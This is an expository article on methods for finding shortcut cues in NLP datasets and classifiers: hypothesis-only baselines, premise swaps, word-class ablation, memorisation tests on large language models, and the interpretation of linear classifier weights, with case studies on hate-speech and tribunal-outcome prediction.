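Names should not affect the label, so a fall in accuracy when they are masked suggests a shortcut. An analyst can also remove words that a person would need to answer. If accuracy stays above chance, that also suggests a shortcut, because something other than the removed words must still predict the label.

Researchers developed this test mainly on natural language inference, the task in MNLI and SNLI. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labeled entailment, contradiction, or, if neither fits, neutral. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". Without the premise, a reader usually can't tell which label is right.

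### The hypothesis on its own

In 2018, two research groups trained classifiers without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

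Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It reached 69.0% on SNLI. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets and only matched that baseline on the other four. The comparison matters because the network scored 85.3% on one of those four, which would look like a strong result without the baseline.

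The cues in SNLI and MNLI come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers saw a premise, such as a photo caption, and had to write one sentence for each label. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate a contradiction. Poliak and colleagues count 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. "Sleeping" is probably common there because captions describe activities that a sleeping person isn't doing. "Animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment, and the example about dogs in a field in the workers' instructions may have suggested these words.

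*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only accuracy is still high when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so hypotheses from different models seem to share patterns.

Some surviving accuracy comes from sources other than writing habits. In one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, the network correctly labelled "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false without a premise. This requires knowledge about experts and campaigns, but it still lets the network skip the premise. In another dataset, a program had created the hypotheses by swapping words, and the network seems to have relied on the resulting bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses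 that it had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed, and found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 20% of the second.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether ordinary models, which see both sentences, depend on these cues. They called a test item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. The best of three ordinary models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. This is plausible, but the hard items may simply be harder to judge. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard item wrong by definition, so a model that scores 72.7% on them must be using more than the cues that classifier relies on.

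### Whether a model that sees both sentences uses the cue

A high hypothesis-only score shows a cue in the data, but a model trained on pairs may have learned to read the premise anyway.

To test whether NLI models ignore the premise, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis. In one SNLI item, the premise is that a little girl walks an ox through a lush green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert. They rewrote the premise so that the ox carries her through the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. A model that reads only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times. They edited 300 SNLI items this way, all of which a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and another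 300 items from a related task.

RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data, gave the new label for 76% to 90% of items in five of the six kinds of label change, but for only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A word-counting model that saw both sentences got only 16% of all the edited SNLI items right. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise on most items, though the hypothesis may still have misled it on some. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score means a full model *might* be ignoring the premise, and that only testing that model can show whether it is.

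Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test and got more mixed results. They replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen item, which makes the two sentences unrelated and the correct label almost always neutral. They then counted how often a model changed its answer on pairs it had originally called entailment or contradiction. RoBERTa changed 99.8% of its answers on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 73.4% on MNLI, so it gave the same answer for about a quarter of these MNLI pairs despite the unrelated premise.

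Cue strength alone did not explain the difference between datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, one part of the input predicted the label well, yet the models changed about 98% of their answers. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI. Its captions mention "a man" or "a woman" so often that random pairs can seem to describe the same person, and neutral was the right label for only 70% of the 50 pairs they checked.

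Swapping premises misses some shortcuts. A model that relies on word overlap between the sentences would pass the test, since two unrelated sentences share few words. But the test can show differences that ordinary accuracy doesn't. Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs labelled neutral to the MNLI training data of T5, another language model. The share of answers T5 changed after a premise swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 89.3%.

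The same distinction applies outside language inference. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It tests whether a judge follows a cue by moving the cue within the record of the run, leaving the error where it was, and checking whether the answer changes.

### When a hypothesis-only classifier fails

If a high score isn't proof of a shortcut, a low score isn't proof of a clean dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to demonstrate this. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and let the pair of code words determine the label:

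| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label. If a dataset consists only of these nine combinations, a classifier given only one sentence can do no better than chance, but with both sentences it can score 100% by memorising the table, without using the meaning of either sentence.

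Real data contains milder versions. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. With that word, BERT solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard. In one of these, a contradiction, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". BERT may have recognized the contradiction because, in the most similar training examples, children in captions that end with "camera" are usually smiling. Testing the hypothesis or the premise alone cannot reveal this cue, because it depends on words from both.

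### Removing nouns, verbs and other classes

Word-class ablation removes words from both sentences instead of hiding one sentence. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) used a tagger to delete all words of one class from MNLI's test data, training data or both, and measured BERT's accuracy each time. BERT's accuracy on intact data was 83.7%.

| Words removed | Test data only | Training data only | Both |
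|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 69.8% | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| Verbs | 74.0% | 81.4% | 76.3% |
| Adjectives | 74.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |
| Adverbs | 72.4% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 79.3% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 52.9% | 71.1% | 61.3% |

BERT classified about 70% of pairs without nouns correctly, twice the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. The number of words removed does not explain the differences between word classes. Deleting 32,921 determiners from the test data lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, while deleting 17,639 adverbs lowered it by 11.3.

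The figures for adverbs may partly reflect the negation cue, since English taggers usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs. When Talman and colleagues kept adverbs as well as nouns and verbs in the test data, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 62.6%. Keeping pronouns instead of adverbs raised it only to 54.6%, although pronouns are more numerous. This pattern would also appear if BERT used negation properly.

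Surviving accuracy is more worrying when a person could not label the damaged text. BERT correctly labeled one entailment pair that had been reduced to "The, or Where the?" followed by "The of saving", which no reader could label. But it was also right about "To be sure, not all are" followed by "Every single is a". A reader can tell this is probably a contradiction, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. Talman and colleagues argue that sentences without nouns make little sense to people, but they did not measure how accurately people label them. Neither did the two later studies that extended this work, so nobody knows how much of the surviving accuracy a careful reader could match.

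Talman and colleagues also tested ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled a strong model. It has three rounds, each harder than the last. Removing nouns from the test data lowered the accuracy of a larger RoBERTa from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first round and from 44.4% to 32.4%, about chance, on the third. The researchers take these drops as a sign that ANLI contains fewer cues than MNLI.

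The need for a human comparison is even clearer on tasks other than inference. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, repeated the experiment with RoBERTa on eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Removing nouns from the test data lowered accuracy on film-review sentences only from 94.6% to 87.3%. One of those sentences became "an unclassifiably awful in - and", which is nonsense, but "awful" still shows that the review is negative. A model may also guess some of the missing words. On another GLUE task, when all the nouns were removed and a blank marked the position of one, RoBERTa guessed that noun correctly 14.7% of the time.

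### Shortcuts or memorised test items

Large language models might also label damaged items correctly because they have memorised MNLI. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, which may include MNLI, and then usually ask them questions without training them on the task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the ablation experiments on eight such models to test whether memorisation explains their surviving accuracy.

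They used 19 ways of damaging the text for four models that they ran themselves, and fewer for four that they reached through a commercial service. Besides removing single classes, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives or pronouns, they kept only certain classes, shuffled the words or removed the premise. To compare systems with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

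R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_intact − c)

Here s is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. For example, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy on MNLI fell from 90.8% to 73.3% when the nouns were removed. With three labels, c is 33.3%, so R is 100 × (73.3 − 33.3)/(90.8 − 33.3), or about 70%.

Damaged text also pushed many models towards a single answer. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of MNLI items. Where Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could see a model's score for each answer, they corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI by raw accuracy but 49% after the correction. An unnoticed collapse to one answer probably lowered one of the 2022 results. RoBERTa, trained on RTE without nouns, had scored 47.3%, exactly the share of entailments in the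 test data, whereas three new runs averaged 62.9%.

When the nouns were missing, every system that answered directly, including a RoBERTa trained on the task, kept a much larger share on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Size made little difference on MNLI, where OLMo 3 kept 68% at 7B and 70% at 32B. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both tasks (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI). This result comes from one model on 400 items per task, without the correction, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

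If memorisation explained the contrast, the models should be more familiar with MNLI than with ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of an earlier OLMo version for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 21% of MNLI's premises but 72% of those in ANLI's first round, where the models kept less of their accuracy. They then compared items whose premises were found with the rest, in 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of damage. Seven combinations showed a reliable difference, in both directions, and about four would be expected by chance. This is good evidence that knowing the source text doesn't help, but a premise can appear on the web without its hypothesis and label. The search found too few hypotheses to test whether knowing those helps.

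The more direct test used items that none of the eight models could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, and two other language models wrote hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other excluded the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the intact pairs without knowing the intended answers. The final set of 368 items contained 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free items on which the volunteers agreed with the intended answer, plus 52 pairs of naturally occurring sentences. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, so the cue-free items have much weaker cues but perhaps still contain some.

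The table gives the share of above-chance performance that each model kept on the new items.

| Model | MNLI-style, no nouns | Cue-free, no nouns | MNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | Cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
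| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on those in the other style. They kept about as much as on MNLI itself, although they could not have memorised these items. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", "no" and "never", all seven models tested kept more accuracy on the other style. If one style were simply easier to label with words missing, the models should have kept more accuracy on it in both conditions.

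The reversal alone doesn't prove that the models took a shortcut, because 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation word, and a model that used both sentences properly would also fail without that word. A comparison within the MNLI-style items gives stronger evidence. Without nouns, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. The models therefore lost the least accuracy where the hypothesis alone gave away the answer. These results still call for some caution, since most items had only one annotator and the hypotheses without known cues were also longer.

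The evidence is less uniform on the original MNLI. With the nouns removed, Qwen and both OLMo models lost less accuracy on the giveaway items than on the cue-free ones, but GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the giveaway items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accept that they can't rule out memorised MNLI items for the commercially hosted models, whose training data is unknown. Surviving accuracy also doesn't show that a model uses the cue when the text is intact. All eight models were right on at least 93% of the intact cue-free items, so they can work out the answer without the usual cues.

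Prior knowledge can also keep accuracy up. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested five of the models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. They measured how well each model's scores separated questions with a yes answer from those with a no answer. Without the evidence, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better on recent test sets than always answering yes. The models had probably already learned the biology, so it would be a mistake to treat their surviving accuracy as proof of a cue in the questions.

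## Reading the strongest weights of a linear classifier

Masking names or deleting nouns tests a class of words that the analyst chose in advance. A linear classifier does not require that choice, because training gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, and the analyst can start by examining the words with the largest weights. Reading them takes minutes and can reveal cues that nobody had thought of. The weights are easy to misread, though, because each depends on the scale of the word's feature and on the other words in the vocabulary. A word can have a large weight without predicting the label at all.

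### The procedure

1. Fit a regularised logistic regression to the labelled texts.
2. Sort the vocabulary by signed weight, so that the words that push hardest towards one label are at the top and those that push hardest towards the other are at the bottom.
3. Read the first 50 or 100 words at each end.
4. Look up every surprising word in the training texts that contain it.
5. Decide whether the word belongs to the task, or whether a writer could change it and leave the correct label as it was.

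Regularisation means penalising large weights during training. With labels y of +1 and −1, training looks for the weights that minimise

Σ ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))) + λ Σ w_t²

The first sum runs over the training texts and is small when the scores have the right sign and are far from zero. The second runs over the vocabulary, and λ sets how much it counts. Without the second sum, the weight of a name that occurs in three reviews, all favourable, would keep growing, because every increase improves the fit a little.

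scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library, demonstrates the audit on messages from four online discussion groups, about atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. It uses a ridge classifier, another regularised linear model, which learns one list of weights per group. For atheism, the five leading words were "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". Looking up "caltech" in the messages led to lines that quote a participant called Keith, whose email address was at the California Institute of Technology. The classifier was partly recognising the group by its members. After the developers stripped headers, signatures and quoted messages and trained again, both words left the top five, and the classifier put 76% of test messages in the right group. The new list for atheism starts with "don",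 presumably what remained of "don't" when the program split it at the apostrophe, so one round of cleaning does not end the audit.

The list can only contain features that the classifier has. The developers had excluded very common English words such as "of". This is standard practice when the topic matters, but it hides cues of style. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) describes a case where this exclusion would have mattered. A word-counting classifier told paraphrased training texts from the originals with an AUC of about 97%. (AUC is the chance that a random text of one kind gets a higher score than a random text of the other, so guessing gives 50%.) Its most predictive words included "of", "will" and "that", which suggests that the classifier was detecting side effects of the rewriting rather than a difference in content.

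### Scale and frequency

A weight is the change in the score when a feature rises by one unit, so it depends on the unit. If an analyst multiplies a feature by c and divides its weight by c, every prediction stays the same, but the feature's word can move up or down the list of strongest weights.

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows how misleading this can be, using a 1985 survey of 534 workers. In a linear model of their wages, the largest weight is −0.117, for not belonging to a union, while a year of work experience has a weight of only 0.035. But union membership is either 0 or 1, and experience ranges over decades. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives about 0.05 for union membership and 0.43 for experience, which reverses the order.

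TF-IDF creates the same problem for words. In the earlier example, its factor was about 0.7 for a common word and 6.9 for a rare name. If both have a weight of 0.2, one occurrence of the common word adds 0.14 to the score and one of the name adds 1.38, before any adjustment for the length of the text. Scale also affects training, because a feature with large values needs only a small weight to change the score by the same amount. The penalty therefore restrains it less, and the classifier tends to rely on it more.

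Even when features are on a common scale, a weight does not show how often its word occurs. The next table gives invented weights for three words. Each feature is 1 if the review contains the word and 0 if it doesn't.

| Word | Share of reviews | Weight | Weight × mean | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagal | 0.1% | −2.1 | −0.002 | −0.07 |
| boring | 4% | −1.4 | −0.056 | −0.27 |
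| film | 95% | −0.2 | −0.190 | −0.04 |

Each measure puts a different word first. Weight alone tends to rank rare names highest. Weight times the mean, the measure behind the newsgroup lists, is the word's average contribution to the score. It puts "film" first, even though a word that occurs in nearly every review acts much like a constant. Multiplying the weight by the standard deviation avoids this problem and puts "boring" first. Sorting by the last column is better for explaining overall accuracy. But the list is also worth reading in order of weight alone, because a rare word with a large weight can determine how the few texts that contain it are classified, which matters if the word is the name of an ethnic group.

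### Weights and single-word label statistics

The analyst can also look for cues without training anything, by counting how often each word occurs with each label. Two statistics are common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the label's share among texts containing word t with its share overall:

PMI(t, y) = log( p(y | t) / p(y) )

It is zero when the word carries no information about the label. Because it ignores how many texts the estimate rests on, a word that occurs once gets the highest possible value for whatever label it happened to have, so researchers who rank words by PMI also drop rare ones at some arbitrary cut-off. The z-statistic takes the number of occurrences n into account:

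z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of the label among the word's occurrences, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. Suppose half of all reviews are favourable. A word that occurs three times, always in favourable reviews, has a PMI of 1 (using base-2 logarithms) and a z of 1.7. A word that occurs 1,000 times, 600 of them in favourable reviews, has a PMI of only 0.26 but a z of 6.3, so the evidence that it is associated with the label is much stronger.

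An analyst who tests a whole vocabulary will find some high z values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words tested. For the 28,000 words in SNLI and a level of 0.01, the threshold is a z of about 5. The words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", and for "entailment" it was "there". Few people would suspect these words, and they would rank low by PMI because their label shares are only slightly skewed.

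The number of words that pass the test is a poor measure of artefacts by itself, because z grows with the square root of n. A random 24% of SNLI had far fewer such words than the full dataset. *CKBP v2* (2023), a test set for commonsense knowledge, had 83 in a vocabulary of 3,852. Its creators took this as a sign of relatively few artefacts, but a small test set would have few such words in any case.

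Label statistics treat each word separately, but training sets all the weights together, so a weight measures what a word adds when the other words stay the same. In the wage survey, older workers earned more, yet age had a negative weight because the model also included experience, which rises with age. If reviewers who name Spielberg also tend to write "masterpiece", his name will have a high z, but the classifier may give it a weight near zero because "masterpiece" already accounts for the praise. Both values are correct, because the name is a cue in the data that this classifier hardly uses.

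### Words that always occur together

Setting weights jointly can also hide a cue that the classifier uses. Suppose "Steven" occurs in exactly the same reviews as "Spielberg", once in each. Only the sum of their two weights affects any score. If the best total is 1.3, the penalty is 1.3²λ = 1.69λ when one word gets all of it, but 2 × 0.65²λ = 0.845λ when each word gets half. Training therefore splits the weight evenly, and both words drop down the list, perhaps below the point where the analyst stops reading. With ten such words, each would get a tenth. In the newsgroup data, "keith" and "caltech" came from the same email address and probably shared a weight in this way, though both weights were large enough to stay near the top.

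Some classifiers are trained with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, Σ|w_t|, instead of squared weights. The penalty is then the same however a fixed total is split between two positive weights, so training may put all the weight on "Steven" and leave "Spielberg" at exactly zero. An analyst who looked up only the surname would wrongly conclude that the director's name has no effect on the classifier's output.

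When words overlap only partly, their weights can change a lot from one sample of the data to another. In the wage survey, for example, the developers refitted the model on many subsets, and the weights for age and experience moved in opposite directions, with one positive whenever the other was negative. After they dropped age, the weight for experience barely changed between subsets. For text, an analyst can refit the classifier on several random samples and distrust any weight that keeps changing. Adding up the weights of words that usually appear together also helps, provided their features are on the same scale.

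### A large weight on a word that predicts nothing

Some words have large weights although they are unrelated to the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with a pair of sensors:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The signal s indicates the label, and d is a disturbance, such as the patient's heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is equal in magnitude to the first's, although the second sensor measures only the disturbance. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

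A word can have a large weight without predicting the label if it corrects for another word's ambiguity. In film reviews, "bad" may be a criticism or part of the title of the comedy *Bad Santa*. Let s be the number of times it is a criticism and d the number of times it is in the title, and suppose that "Santa" occurs only in the title. The count of "bad" is then s + d and the count of "Santa" is d. A classifier that scores how unfavourable a review is does best with a weight of 1 for "bad" and −1 for "Santa", so that the title cancels out. "Santa" will therefore rank high among the words that indicate a favourable review, even if critics were evenly divided about the film. In that case it doesn't predict the label, so it isn't a spurious cue. Dropping it from the vocabulary would make the classifier worse, because every mention of the title would then count as a criticism. Masking wouldn't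 rule it out as a shortcut either, because masking "Santa" alone changes the score.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights w into a pattern a, which describes how strongly each feature varies with the score:

a = Cov(x) w / Var(score)

Cov(x) is the table of variances and covariances of the features. If s and d are independent and each has variance 1, then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The score is s, so its variance is 1. The first entry of the pattern is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The pattern is (1, 0), which is correct because the second sensor contains no signal.

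The uninformative feature can even get the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average on x₁ but not on x₂, and the noise in the two features is correlated. The best weights for x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 1 to 2. On its own, x₁ correlates with the label at 0.83 and x₂ at 0.04, but the weighted sum correlates at 0.92. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

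These are constructed cases, so they show that suppressors can occur but not how common they are among word counts. Still, suppressors can arise under fairly ordinary conditions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model needs the patient's age as an input to determine whether a reading is high. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the problem also affects common methods for explaining more complex models.

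The pattern does not replace the weights. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) puts the difference this way: the weights concern where a concept can be detected, and the pattern concerns where it is. The two point in the same direction for every label only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which word counts never are. The pattern also has a blind spot of its own. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, it is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the label, so it is close to a single-word label statistic. It would list "Spielberg" in the example where "masterpiece" does all the work. An analyst learns most by comparing the weights with the label statistics:

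| Weight | Tie to the label when counted alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Strong | The classifier uses the word to predict the label |
| Large | Weak | The word cancels part of another word's effect, or is too rare for the count to be conclusive |
| Small | Strong | Other words carry the same information |

### Sorting the list with matched sentences

Someone still has to judge which of the strongly weighted words are spurious, and repeat the work for each new dataset. Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to identify the spurious words. They first fitted a logistic regression to each of four datasets and kept every word whose absolute weight was above 1.0 (0.7 for one dataset of tweets), which left between 270 and 366 candidates per dataset.

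For each candidate, they estimated what the word itself contributes to the label. Their program took a sentence containing the word, removed the word, and searched the dataset for the sentence without that word whose wording was most similar around the gap. It compared up to five words on either side, using BERT's activations. The estimated effect of word w is the average difference between the labels of the paired sentences:

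τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here y_s is the label (+1 or −1) of a sentence containing w, y_s* is the label of its match, and N is the number of pairs. For example, a favourable sentence containing "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched an unfavourable one containing "It's rare to see a movie that", so this pair contributes 2. A sentence containing "under the direction of Spielberg" matched one containing "under the direction of Kevin", and both were favourable, so that pair contributes 0.

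The matched sentences also differ in other words, and some candidates have no close match. Wang and Culotta therefore used τ_w as only one of the inputs to the second classifier, which is also a logistic regression. The other inputs included how similar the matches were, the effect estimated from only the five closest matches, the word's original weight, and the differences between the matched contexts' activations. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a weight of 1.3 and τ_w had a weight of 0.8. All inputs were on the same scale, so these weights are comparable, although the inputs are probably correlated.

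To train and test this classifier, people labelled some of the candidates as spurious or genuine. For the two toxicity datasets, they considered only words associated with toxic comments. The table gives the classifier's AUC for separating spurious candidates from genuine ones. The last column gives the AUC when the classifier was trained on the other dataset for the same task, for example on Kindle reviews when tested on film reviews.

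| Dataset | Texts | Words labelled spurious | Words labelled genuine | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,662 | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 20,232 | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 15,216 | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 6,774 | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

The classifier is useful for ordering a list but not reliable enough to replace a reader. On Kindle reviews, it ranked a random pair of words wrongly about a third of the time. It wrongly labelled "parasites" as a spurious sign of toxicity and "draw" as a genuine word in the book reviews. Wang and Culotta trace many of the errors to genuine words that were too rare to have good matches. Transfer between datasets worked about as well as training on the same dataset, with two scores higher and two lower. They write that tweets were the exception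 and did worse with transfer, but in their figures tweets gained six points and Wikipedia comments lost ten. With so few labelled words, differences of a few points mean little.

They removed words from the original classifiers' vocabularies in the order of this ranking. They measured worst-case accuracy, which is accuracy on the sentences that spurious words make misleading. It rose for toxicity as it had for reviews, by up to 20 points on Wikipedia comments and 30 on tweets. The toxicity gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because the misleading sentences there are all harmless and every candidate word pushes the score towards "toxic". Removing even a genuinely toxic word would therefore tend to raise accuracy on them. The film reviews are a fairer test because they include misleading sentences of both labels, and the learned order did much better on them than removing the strong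 words at random. On Kindle reviews, an order learned from film reviews seemed to work better than one learned from Kindle reviews. Keeping only words from a published list of sentiment words did worse than the learned orders on all four datasets, partly because such lists lack words like "typo", which describes a real fault in an e-book.

### Taking suspects from a linear model to a neural one

A neural classifier has no such list of word weights, but the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same texts can suggest which words it may be using as shortcuts. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Of these posts, 2,027 were labelled as hate. They picked 25 terms that identify groups, such as "muslim", "gay", "black" and "women", from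 the words with the top weights in a logistic regression.

To test whether such words alone make a classifier predict hate speech, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the terms and assumed that none is hate speech. The linear classifier flagged 24% of these articles and BERT flagged 22%, so in this case the linear model's weights pointed to a problem that BERT also had.

Kennedy and colleagues tried two corrections. One was to delete the 25 terms from all training and test texts. The other kept the terms but added a penalty to BERT's training objective:

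α Σ φ(w)²

The sum runs over the group terms in a text. The attribution score φ(w) is the average drop in the hate score when the program masks the term w, computed over several versions of the surrounding words. The penalty discourages BERT from relying on the term alone but still allows it to use the term in combination with its context. α sets the penalty's strength.

| Classifier | F1 on Gab posts | *New York Times* articles not flagged |
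|---|---|---|
| Linear | 59.6% | 75.6% |
| Linear, terms deleted | 53.4% | 89.7% |
| BERT | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| BERT, terms deleted | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| BERT, penalty with α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| BERT, penalty with α = 1 | 66.7% | 90.1% |

Deleting the terms cut false alarms by more than half but made both classifiers worse at finding hate speech. This is expected because an insult often counts as hate speech only if it is aimed at a group. Like "not" in sentence pairs, group terms are evidence a model should use in context. The stronger penalty reduced false alarms just as much, and F1 with the penalty was within the variation between BERT's ten training runs.

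A second dataset shows why the suspects need testing on the neural model itself. On sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues found ten of the same terms among the linear classifier's strongest words. That classifier flagged a third of the *New York Times* articles containing them, but BERT flagged only 8%. Someone who had read the linear weights and assumed that BERT behaved alike would have greatly overestimated its bias. (Some attribution methods avoid this gap by fitting a linear stand-in to the neural model's own outputs.)

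### Phrases that give away a verdict

Auditors still choose linear classifiers because the weights are readable. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), which audits a fake-news corpus partly by deleting the top-weighted words, gives this as one reason for using a linear model. Another is that if such a simple model scores almost perfectly, sophisticated inference cannot explain the score.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) examined classifiers that predict whether a claim before the UK Employment Tribunal succeeds. Real forecasting would use documents from before the decision, but researchers can rarely get these, so they use the published judgments. Judges write those after deciding, so the wording can reveal the outcome. The data covered 33,158 claims, each with a short description, a summary of the facts, and a label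 of win, loss or other.

Their best linear classifier used TF-IDF values for 5,000 three-word phrases. They had DeepSeek, a language model, go through all 5,000 and mark those that could reveal the result, rather than starting from the largest weights. DeepSeek marked 200 phrases without seeing the weights. This is a strength of the design because a reader who knows that a phrase counts heavily towards "loss" may be inclined to find it suspicious. The marked phrases were more likely than the others to have very large weights. One marked phrase, "claimant failed to", pointed to a loss.

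Identifying giveaways was much less certain for these phrases than for single words in film reviews. A law professor and a doctoral student agreed on 73% of a sample of 30 phrases, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on 53%, about as often as random guessing would. Another marked phrase with a large weight, "unauthorised deduction from", pointed to a win. It may only describe the type of claim, which is known before any hearing, since employees can sue over unlawful deductions from wages. Reading the phrase in context would help settle this.

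| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 62.3% |
| Full | 200 phrases masked | 60.9% |
| 200 phrases masked | 200 phrases masked | 61.6% |
| 200 phrases only | 200 phrases only | 56.1% |

The 200 phrases alone predict the outcome well, and better than law doctoral students, who scored about 51% with the full summaries. Watson and colleagues read the fall from 62.3% to 60.9% after masking as proof that the original classifier depends on these phrases. But the fall is small for a test set of 1,128 claims, and they don't compare it with the fall from masking 200 other phrases. Masking phrases with large weights can cause only a small fall because the phrases may occur in few claims, or other phrases may carry the same information.

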